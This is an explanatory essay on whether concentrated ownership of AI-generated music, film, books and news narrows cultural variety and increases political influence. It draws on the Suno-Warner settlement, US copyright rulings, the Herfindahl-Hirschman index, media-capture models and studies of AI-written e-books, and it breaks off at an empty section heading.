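# Concentrated ownership of AI-generated media and control over cultural narratives

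## What is owned when media are made with AI, and how concentration is measured

Media concentration is the degree to which a few owners hold most of a media market, measured by revenue, audience or traffic. Long before AI, people worried that a handful of newspaper or television owners might narrow what the public reads and hears, and might use their reach to influence politics. Generative models, which are AI systems that learn from existing works and produce new text, sound, images or video on request, have raised the issue again because they change what it costs to make a song or a film and which parts of it anyone can own. If a few firms produce or control a large share of the films, music, games and news made with AI, what happens to the range of stories people encounter and to political influence?

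In a fully AI-generated work, a model does almost everything, usually from a short written request called a prompt. In an AI-assisted work, people use a model for part of the job. For instance, the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie uses AI to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with producers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Many works fall between the two, which is a problem because American copyright law treats fully generated and assisted works very differently.

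### One song, from catalogue to listener

Telisha Jones, a designer from Mississippi, is behind the virtual R&B singer Xania Monet. She writes the lyrics, and Suno, the music generator that Gatie also uses, turns them into finished songs. One of them, "Let Go, Let God", reached No. 21 on a Billboard gospel chart in 2025. A $3 million contract followed, according to The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*.

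To generate a song like that, Suno's model had to learn from existing recordings, and record labels and music publishers own the copyrights in most commercially valuable ones. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in June 2024 over training without permission. Warner settled in November 2025, while Universal and Sony are still in court. Under the settlement, Suno agreed to build licensed models and retire the old ones, and in September 2026 it launched the replacements, called v6. Suno's product chief told Axios that the company had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's own users, and that rightsholders would get a share of revenue on terms Suno would not disclose. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the launch announcement did not specify which catalogues Suno used or how much of them.

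Suno owns its trained model and rents out access to it, so its power over the songs comes from its contracts with users. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) limited downloads from September 3 to 20 a month on the cheaper paid plan, 60 a month on the more expensive one, and seven in total for people who don't pay. Extra downloads cost money, and work done in the company's professional Studio software is exempt. Subscribers must use a download on a song before they can release, sell or license it. Suno also forbids users to record a song as it plays, reserves the right to watermark the file, and bars commercial use of remixes on every plan. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* traces the download caps to the Warner settlement. Warner, a catalogue owner, thus used its copyrights to shape what millions of people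 may do with songs it did not help write. Suno's rival Udio disabled downloads altogether after settling with Universal, so songs made with Udio stay on its platform.

The person who writes the prompt and edits the result comes third. Jones owns her lyrics, but it is less clear what she owns in the rest. Suno's current terms assign to paying subscribers whatever rights Suno has in the output, but Terms.law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide to those terms, explains that such an assignment cannot create a copyright where none exists. The commercial restrictions bind subscribers whether or not the output is copyrighted, because they are promises to Suno. Subscribers also license their material back to Suno, which may use it, without paying them, to improve the models that generate future music.

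Distribution comes last. Companies such as Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore deliver recordings to streaming services, which decide what to recommend. Distributors and streaming services can control a song's access to listeners without owning any part of it. Believe blocked songs made with Suno in April 2026 but had become Suno's partner by September, and songs made with Suno can now qualify for release through Believe and TuneCore. Suno's *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?* warns users that some distributors reject songs that do not qualify for copyright. Films follow much the same route, from a studio's library to a streaming service's home page.

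### Copyright without a human author

The leading American case concerns "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image produced by the Creativity Machine, an AI system built by computer scientist Stephen Thaler. Thaler applied to register the image in 2019. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that he listed the machine as sole author and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused the application. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. The refusal therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in another case.

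Thaler disclaimed any human contribution, which made the question easy. Most people who use these tools would claim some, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is more useful for them. Using AI affects protection only when it stands in for human creativity rather than assisting it. Whatever a person wrote, drew or arranged stays protected, even inside a work that also contains generated material. A prompt on its own is not enough, at least with the technology generally available when the Office wrote. The Office based its reasoning on control and used a generated picture of a cat as an example. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and a human hand that nobody had asked for. The Office concluded that a person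 who leaves all those details to the system has not determined the work's expression.

Applied to Xania Monet, this means that Jones owns the lyrics, but any melody, harmony and vocal performance generated by the model may belong to nobody. A competitor could perhaps copy the tune without the words. Ranade (2025), in *Xania Monet Monet Monet*, calls the position a headache for entertainment lawyers, and the Office's case-by-case approach will not resolve it soon.

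Other countries have different rules. The United Kingdom's 1988 copyright act gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. This might well cover a Suno user, though Terms.law says the clause is untested on AI music. India's Copyright Office rejected an application that named an AI system, DABUS, as author. According to Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, it did so after the system's American creator refused to amend the authorship details. The Indian office objected to the named author, whereas the United States denies copyright to a purely generated work whoever is named as author.

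### Where the value goes

If anyone can generate a passable song in a minute and nobody can stop others from copying it, the song by itself will not sell for much. Buyers will pay for what they cannot get from a prompt: permission to use a famous catalogue, a character audiences already love, a recognisable voice, or a place near the top of the app.

The American rule has a similar, somewhat uneven effect. A human-made work stays protected where it remains perceptible in an AI output, so a studio that feeds its own drawings of a well-known character into a video model still has rights in that character when it appears on screen. A newcomer who uses the same model to create a new character from a prompt may have none. Different law covers voices, but artists are fighting over those too. In September 2026, Jason Isbell and other musicians filed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting artists'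 identities without consent, a claim Suno says is without merit. The company is planning opt-in products that let fans pay to play with a participating artist's work. According to Constantin, the labels are already being paid, while the artists must wait for these products to be released.

This argument has limits. Jones had almost no back catalogue and still got a record deal, presumably because a persona with an audience and a body of human-written lyrics is worth something. A lack of copyright is also not much of a problem for the firm that sells the tool. Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026, and it earns that money whether or not its customers can sue people who copy their work. In film, scripts and performances by people will keep much AI-assisted work under copyright. The shift towards catalogues and distribution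 should therefore be strongest where people contribute least to the work.

### Owners, views and what people actually hear

Ownership matters here mainly because it might affect variety, which can mean several things. External pluralism is diversity that comes from having many independent owners. Internal pluralism is diversity of views and content within one owner's outlets, which many countries require of their public broadcasters. Exposure diversity is the range of content people see or hear, as opposed to what is available to them.

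External pluralism, internal pluralism and diversity of exposure can differ widely. If a country's ten radio stations have ten owners but all read out the same news agency's bulletin, external pluralism is high, yet a listener who changes station learns nothing new. A country whose only broadcaster is a public one, with ten channels and a duty to air every party's case, has no external pluralism but a good deal of internal pluralism. If nine in ten listeners never leave the football channel, however, their exposure is just as narrow as in the first country. Similarly, a million independent producers of AI music might all rely on one model and sound alike, or they might make very different songs that no streaming app ever recommends.

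### Counting owners

The usual yardstick looks only at owners. It is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of every firm, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains, the figure approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Squaring gives large firms more than proportionate weight. Take five owners with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent:

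900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

An HHI of 2,250 is easier to understand when converted into a number of owners. If N firms are all the same size, each has a share of 100/N, and the index is N × (100/N)², or 10,000/N. Gideon Rosenbluth's 1955 essay *Measures of Concentration* noted this reciprocal relation. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same concentration, called the "effective owners". Here that is 10,000/2,250, or about 4.4, which is lower than the actual five because the owners are unequal in size.

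If the owners with 25 and 15 per cent merge, 40² = 1,600 replaces their separate squares, 625 and 225. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. Here the rise is 2 × 25 × 15 = 750, which takes the index to 3,000 and reduces the number of effective owners to 3.3. American regulators call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so this market was already highly concentrated before the merger.

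All of this depends on what market shares are measured in. ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) says it is usually revenue. Revenue suits economists concerned with prices, but it is a poorer guide to culture, where a free song or news item can reach millions of people and earn almost nothing. The table below uses an invented music market with the same five companies, two streaming apps, and 1,000 hobbyists. The hobbyists all make their songs with a single AI generator, and the companies use none.

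| Unit | Shares in per cent | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, by owner | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10; hobbyists near 0 | 2,250 | 4.4 |
| Titles, by owner | companies 4 each; hobbyists 0.08 each | 86 | 116 |
| Hours of listening, by owner | 40, 25, 15, 10, 5; hobbyists 0.005 each | 2,575 | 3.9 |
| Traffic, by streaming app | 60, 40 | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| Titles, by AI generator or company | generator 80; companies 4 each | 6,480 | 1.5 |

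Every row describes the same market. Measured by titles, it has 116 effective owners and appears to be made up of many small producers, although hobbyists get only 5% of listening hours. When the same titles are grouped by the system that made them, the effective number falls to 1.5.

Where the market's boundary is drawn can distort the measure just as much. Suppose recorded music is a quarter of a wider audio market that includes podcasts, radio and audiobooks, and that thousands of tiny owners hold the other three quarters. Each music company's share falls to a quarter of what it was, and the square of its share falls to a sixteenth. The five-company market that scored 2,250 now scores about 141, equivalent to 71 equal-sized owners, and the merger adds 47 points instead of 750. Merging companies therefore have a reason to prefer the wider boundary. With AI, the right boundary is hard to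 determine even for a disinterested party, because it is unclear whether a song generator competes with record labels, supplies them, or does both.

Much of the argument over AI and media ownership is about which of these counts to believe. One camp holds that fewer owners mean fewer voices and more political power for the owners who remain. Another holds that cheap production spreads control, because people who could never have paid for a studio or a newsroom can now make finished work. A third holds that both camps measure the wrong thing, because power now lies with whoever owns the AI models and the distribution.

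## The view that fewer owners mean fewer voices and more political power

Ben Bagdikian, a former newspaper reporter, warned in *The Media Monopoly* (1983) that the heads of 50 corporations controlled more than half the information and ideas reaching 220 million Americans (quoted in FAIR's *Media Monopoly Revisited*). His count had fallen to five by *The New Media Monopoly* (Bagdikian, 2004): Time Warner, Disney, News Corporation, Viacom and Bertelsmann. Each, he wrote, had "more communications power than was exercised by any despot or dictatorship in history".

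In *The Media Brokers*, Bagdikian (1987) worried about owners' influence on which subjects the news emphasizes. He did not think owners routinely ordered editors to lie. He accepted that the overt control of the old press barons had mostly ended, and that the major media carried news every day that their owners disliked. But he argued that some subjects get a brief, accurate mention and then disappear, while others are repeated day after day until they become part of public thinking. Editors who protect an owner's interests give a professionally respectable reason for their choices, so readers and even colleagues have trouble noticing. He took a similar view of culture in general, arguing that journalists, writers, artists and producers could together portray society truthfully only if the institutions they worked through were diverse.

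The communications scholar Robert McChesney argued in *Welcome to Havana, Mr Corleone* (2004) that replacing the media moguls would change little, because the American system exists to maximise profit for a few large companies. In openDemocracy's *Media corporations versus democracy*, he gave the example of foreign news, which companies cut because it costs a lot and earns little. People who rarely see foreign news develop no taste for it, so hardly anyone expresses interest in it in market surveys.

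### Are there really so few owners?

For his 1987 count, Bagdikian listed the companies that together had at least half of the business in each medium: 15 in newspapers, six in magazines, three in television, ten in books and four in film. Several companies were on more than one list, so the 38 entries came to 29 companies, down from 46 in 1981. Much of the fall probably came from magazines, where by his account the number of dominant companies went from 20 to six. He also warned that, at the going rate of mergers, one firm would virtually control all major American media by the 1990s, which did not happen.

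Benjamin Compaine, a media researcher, rejected this view. In Reason's *Domination Fantasies*, he treated American media as a single industry and found that its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, rose from 206 in 1986 to 268 in 1997. That is equivalent to going from about 49 equal-sized owners to 37, and the industry was still far less concentrated than car manufacturing, at 2,506. The ten largest companies had 38% of revenue in the mid-1980s and 41% in the late 1990s, but they were often different companies. CBS, for example, fell from first place to outside the top ten. Compaine added in openDemocracy's *The myths of encroaching global media ownership* that the newspaper publisher Gannett increased its revenue by 69% between 1986 and 1997 but lost share because the industry grew by 188%. Looser ownership rules also did not always reduce choice. In 1986 regulators let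 one company own 12 television stations instead of seven, and News Corporation used the extra stations to launch Fox, the first successful new network in thirty years.

Jack Shafer made a simpler objection in Slate in 2004. He listed influential news organisations that Bagdikian's five companies did not control, including a dozen of the top newspaper chains, the Associated Press, Reuters, NPR and Bloomberg. The list is hard to reconcile with Bagdikian's statement that the five owned most American newspapers.

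Compaine's critics objected to what he measured. McChesney said he had never claimed that the media were healthy in the 1980s, so a small change since then did not answer his argument. He added that the same few conglomerates owned most of the commercially viable new cable channels. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker objected to treating the media as a single industry. Baker (2002), in *Media Concentration*, asks readers to imagine ten media companies of equal size, nine of which only deliver content while the tenth makes all of it. The index is a low 1,000, yet one company decides what everybody sees. Baker also denied that power over prices, which competition authorities look for, is a good guide to power over content. A newspaper that replaces local reporting with sport may gain as many readers as it loses, so its owner can have great freedom over what the paper contains without being able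 to charge more for it.

Compaine was right about the overall numbers, and Bagdikian's "five" was an exaggeration. But the concentration index of 268 combines everything from film studios to magazines, so it can be low even when a town has only one newspaper. According to Baker, 689 American cities and towns had competing dailies in 1910, and only 14 did by 2002.

### Dispersed ownership as a safeguard

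In *Viewpoint diversity and media ownership*, Baker bases his case against concentration on the idea that democracy means sharing political power widely and roughly equally. His argument does not depend on any of these counts. Voting is only part of that power, because public debate shapes what people vote for, so he wants media ownership spread as widely as practical. He accepts that some speakers will always attract much larger audiences than others, but he sees no reason why one owner should have many outlets.

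Baker also regards dispersed ownership as a safety measure. His usual example of the danger is Silvio Berlusconi, who bought Italy's three main private television networks and, Baker says, used them to get elected prime minister twice. Baker compares media policy to the design of nuclear power plants, where engineers should not run an unnecessary risk of catastrophe even if none has ever occurred. When two researchers studied five newspaper mergers and found no systematic loss of editorial diversity, he called the result "entirely irrelevant" to the main reasons for opposing mergers.

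People still make this argument. Jolly and Pickard, in *Towards a Media Democracy Agenda*, extend Baker's principle, "as wide as practical a dispersal of power over public discourse", to digital platforms. Ashley (2026), in *One Company Now Controls CNN, CBS, HBO, and Paramount*, applies Bagdikian's warning to the October 2026 merger that put CNN and CBS News under one chief executive, David Ellison. Ellison denies interfering in coverage, but by Baker's reasoning the merger would be a mistake even if everyone believed him.

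That makes the argument strong but hard to test, because no run of well-behaved owners could count against it. Engineers also weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against the odds of an accident, and Baker says little about the odds. Compaine cites government studies in which stations owned by the big networks produced nearly 25% more news and public affairs programmes than affiliates with other owners. He also points out that some of the most biased American newspapers of the twentieth century, such as Robert McCormick's *Chicago Tribune*, had local owners. Baker could fairly answer that a biased owner does more damage with fifty newspapers than with one.

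### The price of silence

Baker claims that a corrupt government has a harder time when it must corrupt more owners. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, by the economists Besley and Prat (2005), uses a model of media capture to work out how much harder. Media capture is control of formally independent media through ownership, money or pressure.

Suppose a bad politician is in office and every outlet has proof of it. Voters will find out before the election only if the media tell them. In this model, outlets cannot invent news, but they can withhold it. The politician privately offers each outlet a reward for staying silent, such as cash or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. If even one outlet publishes, all the voters learn the truth, so silencing only some of the outlets gains the politician nothing.

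Outlets that publish the scandal share an audience worth an amount *a*, so if ten publish, each earns a tenth of *a*. But if nine have agreed to keep quiet, the tenth can earn the whole of *a* by publishing alone, and it will refuse to stay silent for less. Every outlet is in this position, so the politician has to pay each of them at least *a*, and the total bill rises with the number of outlets.

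Let *n* be the number of independent outlets, *r* the value to the politician of staying in office, and *τ* what the politician must spend to deliver one unit of benefit to an owner. Capture happens when:

n × τ × a < r

If an audience is worth 10, an office is worth 50, and nothing is lost in delivering the bribe (so *τ* is 1), the politician can silence three outlets for 30 but has to let ten publish, because bribing them would cost 100. The threshold is five outlets, where the bribes equal the value of the office. If mergers turn ten owners into three, the politician can afford to bribe them all, even though the remaining owners are no more corrupt than before.

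The cost of delivering the bribe also matters. If strict laws force the politician to spend 2 for every 1 that reaches an owner, bribing even three outlets costs 60, which is more than the politician will spend, so they stay free. Owners with other businesses are easier to reward. For example, the FIAT group, which controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, stood to gain from limits on imports of Asian cars. Buying the media can still be expensive. Besley and Prat cite research on Peru under Alberto Fujimori, whose government paid the media about a hundred times as much as it paid judges and politicians.

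Two extensions of the basic model are important for AI. In the basic model, people switch to whichever outlet has the story. If nobody switches, an outlet that publishes gains only its own regular readers, so each of ten equal outlets will accept 1 instead of 10 to keep quiet. The politician also needs to keep only half the voters uninformed, and can do so by paying five outlets a total of 5, so having ten owners offers almost no protection.

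The other extension lets outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. Only those with good newsrooms uncover the difficult stories, and the politician pays only the outlets that have found something. By that logic, a thousand AI-written news sites with no reporters would add nothing to the cost of suppressing a story that none of them could have found. Even with reporters, a thousand sites with the same owner would count as one, because the politician would have only one person to pay.

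The evidence for the model is thin. In countries where the state owned more than 30% of the newspaper market, leaders had stayed in office about seven years longer on average, and countries with concentrated newspaper ownership also had longer-serving leaders and more corruption. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and say it does not show causation. Causation could run the other way, because leaders who last a long time have plenty of opportunity to put newspapers in friendly hands. Besley and Prat also note that if bias comes from readers who want their beliefs confirmed, or from reporters' own politics, adding more outlets can increase it. The model covers only the suppression of provable facts, which is a small part of what worried Bagdikian. It leaves out cases where no government bribes anyone, such as when a certain kind of family is missing from television drama because no studio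 wants to make the show.

### What AI is said to add

Compaine's best argument, made in Reason, was that thousands of editors, producers, publishers and local managers, rather than the chief executive, decide what the public gets. McChesney thought this too optimistic, but he also described relations between owners and their creative staff as "often tense". An owner who wants a slanted drama series needs writers, editors and actors to make it, and any of them can refuse, tell a reporter or quietly do a bad job. *Media Capture*, a 2026 report by the American advocacy group MediaJustice, describes a cartoonist who resigned from the *Washington Post* after the paper turned down a cartoon critical of its owner, Jeff Bezos. The resignation drew attention to the paper's decision.

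If generative models replace the people who make a programme, the owner no longer needs their consent. Suppose a slanted programme takes ten people to make, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go along is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a model replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. These probabilities are invented, and they probably overstate how likely human staff are to resist, because owners tend to hire people who agree with them, and people who fear for their jobs often keep quiet together.

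So far this argument rests on what staff have done in the past and what models can do now, not on a case of a studio or newsroom that replaced its people with AI and then changed its politics. The closest precedent in Bagdikian's work is automated radio. Clear Channel, then the largest American radio chain, ran most of its stations by remote control with the same recorded material, including six in Minot, North Dakota. When a train derailed there and released a cloud of ammonia, the emergency alert system failed, and police called the stations. According to the news accounts Bagdikian cites, nobody answered for more than an hour and a half. Clear Channel could fill a town's airwaves with almost no staff, but the harm in Minot came from neglect, not propaganda.

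AI might also let an owner change many works at once. A newspaper owner who wants a new political line across a chain has to persuade or replace people in every newsroom. Whoever runs a generative model can add a sentence to the standing instructions that accompany each request, and thousands of later scripts or news summaries may change as a result. Adding such instructions is ordinary engineering, but it is conjecture that owners of film, music or games companies will use them for politics. Doing so would suit the quiet kind of influence Bagdikian described, because it would bypass the editors who might complain about having to cut a scene. But the instruction is a written record, so a single leak could expose the whole scheme. An owner who rents the model from another company also has to follow that company's rules.

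The remaining claim is that large catalogues give their owners an advantage in training AI models. Part of this advantage is already visible. Warner used its recordings to win a say in how Suno's customers may use their songs, and MediaJustice reports that the news publisher News Corp signed a $250 million deal with OpenAI. A studio with a century of films could plausibly train a model that no newcomer could match, because the newcomer would have to buy licences or risk a lawsuit. But so far catalogue owners have only demonstrated bargaining power, and we don't yet know whether audiences will prefer the films or songs their own models make.

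MediaJustice worries more about what technology companies' money does to journalism. It compares newsrooms that depend on Google grants and Meta partnerships to the newspapers of the 1960s, which relied on cigarette advertising and were slow to report the dangers of smoking. It adds that the AI licensing deals tie publishers' income to the growth of an industry they are supposed to cover critically. The deals are documented, but the group's claim that they will soften coverage of AI companies is a prediction. Publishers have not become docile yet. News Corp has a deal with OpenAI but has sued Perplexity, another AI company, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI before licensing its articles to Amazon.

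## The view that cheap production spreads control more widely

Record labels and film studios had power over artists partly because artists could not afford to produce and release work themselves. In *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, the economist Joel Waldfogel (2017) cites a trade body's estimate that releasing a new artist's album in the traditional way cost about $1 million. By the time he wrote, a musician could record at home and put a song on iTunes for about $10.

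On this view, an owner can no longer stop a song or a script by turning it down, because its maker can publish it anyway and let audiences decide. Generative AI extends this to people who can write but can't sing, or who have a story but no film crew. Telisha Jones, for example, reached a Billboard chart using her own lyrics and Suno. The political argument is similar. If the owner of a newspaper chain suppresses coverage of a subject that readers care about, someone else can win those readers by covering it, and low start-up costs make that more likely.

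### Profit as a restraint on owners

Compaine made this case long before generative AI. He argued in *Reason* that media companies follow their audiences because they want to make money. He cited A. J. Liebling, a press critic of the 1940s, who wrote that newspapers could profit by standing up for the underdog because advertisers had to reach the underdog's wife, who bought girdles and baking powder. Compaine added that big studios keep making films with business executives as villains, such as *Erin Brockovich*. Warner Brothers made *ER*, the top-rated television show, and sold it to NBC even though its parent company owned two networks. In ten cities where one company owned both a newspaper and a television station, half of the newspaper-station pairs leaned different ways in the 2000 presidential election.

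Ten cities is a small sample, and a film about a wicked utility company does its studio no political harm. But research on American newspapers gives some support to the general claim that audiences shape slant.

Liebling's example also has a weakness, in that the underdog's wife counts because she buys things. *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) says that viewers influence programming by what they watch, but that likely buyers have more influence because advertisers pay more to reach them. An audience with little money may therefore get few programmes, however large it is. Subscriptions can help by letting people with neglected tastes pay directly for what they want, but they are little use to people who can't afford them.

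### What gatekeepers miss

Waldfogel argues that labels, publishers and studios have to guess which works will sell, and that they guess badly. Only about 5 to 10% of new creative products earn back their costs.

Suppose a label can afford to release ten of the thirty albums that artists offer it, and three of the thirty would be hits. If the label could predict sales perfectly, it would release all three hits, and cheaper production would add only albums less popular than those ten. But if the label's guesses are no better than chance, it will on average release one hit and turn down two. If costs then fall far enough for all thirty albums to come out, listeners get those two hits as well.

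Record labels pick successful albums more often than chance would, but they still reject some that listeners value. Waldfogel and Luis Aguiar studied a tripling in the number of new music releases. They estimated that the extra music was worth about 20 times as much to listeners as it would have been if labels could have predicted what would sell.

If this is right, a growing share of hits should be works that the old gatekeepers would have rejected, and that is what happened. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums rose from about 12% to 35% between 2000 and 2010. Independent films' share of box office and DVD revenue rose from 20% to about 40% between 2000 and 2012. There were no self-published bestsellers when Amazon launched the Kindle in 2007. By 2014, self-published books made up more than 10% of bestsellers, and over 40% in romance.

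Waldfogel's television figures are less convincing as evidence about ownership. The share of the highest-rated new shows from outside the main broadcast networks and HBO grew from under 10% in 1970 to about 75% in 2010. But that share includes shows on cable channels, and McChesney complained that the same conglomerates owned most of the successful channels. Waldfogel also told the American Economic Association that part of the golden age might be temporary, because Netflix and Amazon were spending heavily to become the platform of choice and might stop once one of them had won.

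### Three stations, 98 listeners

Cheap production should matter most to people with unusual tastes, since producers have good reason to serve everyone else. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner concluded that a monopoly might serve such people better than competition.

A hypothetical town has 98 radio listeners. Sixty-six want only comedy, 20 want only news and 12 want only opera, and every listener brings in the same advertising income. The town has three stations with different owners, and if all three broadcast comedy, they get 22 listeners each. A station that switched to news would get 20, so none of them switches, and 32 people have nothing to listen to. If one company owned all three stations, a second comedy station would only take listeners from its first, so the company would offer comedy, news and opera and reach all 98 people.

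The legal scholar Matthew Spitzer used the same reasoning in *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* (2008) to defend mergers between local television stations. In his example, 700 of 1,000 viewers want moderate news, 150 want liberal news and 150 want conservative news. Three rival stations all choose moderate news and get about 233 viewers each. If two merge, their owner gets 467 viewers by keeping both stations moderate but 500 by making one of them liberal, so the merger adds a point of view. Spitzer's paper grew out of consulting work for the broadcasters' trade association, which did not pay for the paper itself. Baker would have replied that the merged company could still silence both of its stations at once.

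Steiner's result depends on listeners switching off when they can't have their favourite. Beebe (1977), in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, gave counterexamples in which people accept a second choice. If the news and opera listeners will accept comedy when nothing else is on, the single owner can reach all 98 people with one comedy station and would only waste money on the other two. Spitzer similarly found that if viewers are willing enough to watch their second choice, the merged company stops offering local news on one of its stations and adds no new viewpoint.

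Another way to serve the minorities is to let more stations open. The table returns to listeners who accept only their favourite type of programme and shows the audience each new station could expect from each type.

| New station | Comedy | News | Opera | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 22 | 20 | 12 | comedy |
| Fourth | 16.5 | 20 | 12 | news |
| Fifth | 16.5 | 10 | 12 | comedy |
| Sixth | 13.2 | 10 | 12 | comedy |
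| Seventh | 11 | 10 | 12 | opera |

With seven stations, everyone has something to listen to, and no one company has to own them all. Competition also works if people accept comedy as a second choice, but it takes more stations. Comedy attracts everyone whose first choice isn't available, so no station offers news until the fifth or opera until the eighth.

But each station has to cover its costs. If running one costs as much as 21 listeners bring in, only the three comedy stations survive. If the cost falls to 15 listeners, a news station and a fourth comedy station can also operate. An opera station can operate only if the cost falls to 12. A monopolist would not run an opera station at a loss either, so once anyone can open a station, the monopolist in Steiner's example no longer serves more people than the rivals do. Its advantage came from the limit of three stations. Radio had such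 a limit because frequencies were scarce, but songs and novels have no comparable limit on their number.

A bigger market, like a lower cost, can make it viable to serve a minority taste. Twelve opera listeners in one town may not be able to support a station, but a station that reaches ten such towns has 120 listeners. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) found this pattern in American radio: places with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners, while a larger white population did not increase the number of those stations. He expected satellite and the internet to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because they could form an audience with similar people elsewhere.

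This is the best theoretical argument for the optimists, and AI strengthens it wherever it lowers the cost of a finished work. But lower costs do not guarantee that every worthwhile work gets made. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, point out that a station's advertising income can fall short of its costs even when its listeners value it at more than it costs to run. Low costs also do not end imitation. If each station needed five listeners to cover its costs, the town could support 13 comedy stations, four news stations and two opera stations.

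Broadcasters with more competitors may also offer lower-quality programmes, according to *Is Having More Channels Really Better?*, which models competition between commercial television stations. Lower quality is a particular problem for news. Spitzer argued that the internet took viewers away from local stations without cutting the stations' costs much, so fewer could afford investigative reporting.

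### More works, but no more hours in the day

The example of the 98 listeners also depends on all of them knowing that the opera station exists. The number of works can triple while people have no more time to read or listen. Compaine conceded in openDemocracy that a campaigner with a dial-up connection could not easily compete with Disney for attention. He thought it was enough that a small site could sometimes break through, as Matt Drudge's did with the Monica Lewinsky affair, and that the mainstream media would pick up anything important. McChesney answered, also in openDemocracy, that the internet had not produced a single new commercially viable content company. Netflix has since proved him wrong, but it was spending $6 billion a year on programmes by 2016, which makes it a weak example of dispersed control.

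Waldfogel replies that the internet has also made it easier to find works people like. A radio station with 100,000 listeners might have to play a song ten times to learn whether they like it, which takes a million listens. A streaming service can try the song on a few people at a time. But he acknowledges that works with a lucky start may keep attracting attention because others have already chosen them.

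Books provide the best test so far of what happens when AI makes creative works much cheaper to produce. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new e-books on Amazon each month roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. They ran previews of about 48,000 books through an AI detector and used the number of reader ratings to estimate each book's popularity. By late 2025, more than 60% of new titles contained AI text.

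Readers benefited modestly from the extra books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased the benefit readers got from new releases in 2025 by about 7%, or between 3% and 10% depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another. The 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no better than before, but lower-ranked books improved. Waldfogel's earlier argument assumed that the additional works would be about as good, on average, as the old ones, but these were not. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than comparable books without it. Most of the difference came from who used AI, since inexperienced and less popular authors were the most likely to adopt it. The ratings gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, so the benefit may grow.

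Authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards, but they may be earning less from each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text and daily sales of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon since January 2023. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these books selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while their revenue grew only ninefold. This gap overstates the fall in revenue per book, because the sample contains no books released before 2023, so its books get older on average over time, and older books usually sell less. A fairer measure is what books earned in the first 90 days after release. By that measure, average revenue for books with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. The exception was fantasy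 and horror, where it rose 35% and where AI had spread latest and least. Demand in these genres may have been changing for other reasons, but the pattern is consistent with cheaply produced books taking readers from other books.

The same data support the optimists on a different point, since no small group of producers was responsible for the rise in AI-generated books. Books with more than a quarter of their text generated by AI grew from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and the most successful one took in $643,000. Among the 385 author names that kept releasing such books after their first, the top quarter accounted for about 60% of the later titles. But some of those names may belong to the same person. One romance writer reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names.

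More people now make genre fiction that sells, though the average book brings in less. Nearly all of them depend on Amazon, which has over two-thirds of the world's e-book market and limits how many books an author can upload in a day. Amazon also requires authors to declare AI-generated text but does not tell readers, who might well choose differently if they knew.

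## The view that AI models and distribution matter more than studios and publishers

Some researchers conclude that counting studios, labels and publishers leaves out companies that now make many of the important choices. A novelist who publishes on Amazon doesn't need a publisher's approval, but still depends on Amazon to show the book to readers and, increasingly, on an AI company's model to help write it. Millions of people may own what they make while a few companies determine what AI models produce most readily and what apps recommend.

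In *Who Owns the Answer*, the media researcher Marius Dragomir (2026) makes this case for news. He considers records of who owns which outlet necessary but no longer sufficient. He argues that an AI company can affect whether a chatbot cites a newspaper without owning the paper, just as a government can capture a newspaper it doesn't own. Under an April 2026 agreement, Microsoft remained OpenAI's main cloud partner and kept its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Neither arrangement would appear in a register of media owners. But the agreement also let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider, so this kind of dependence can lessen.

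Dragomir also distinguishes pluralism from accuracy. If someone asks what parliament passed yesterday, a chatbot can give a correct summary that cites only the government's press release. The person doesn't learn what the opposition or independent reporters thought of the law.

### Five layers behind an answer

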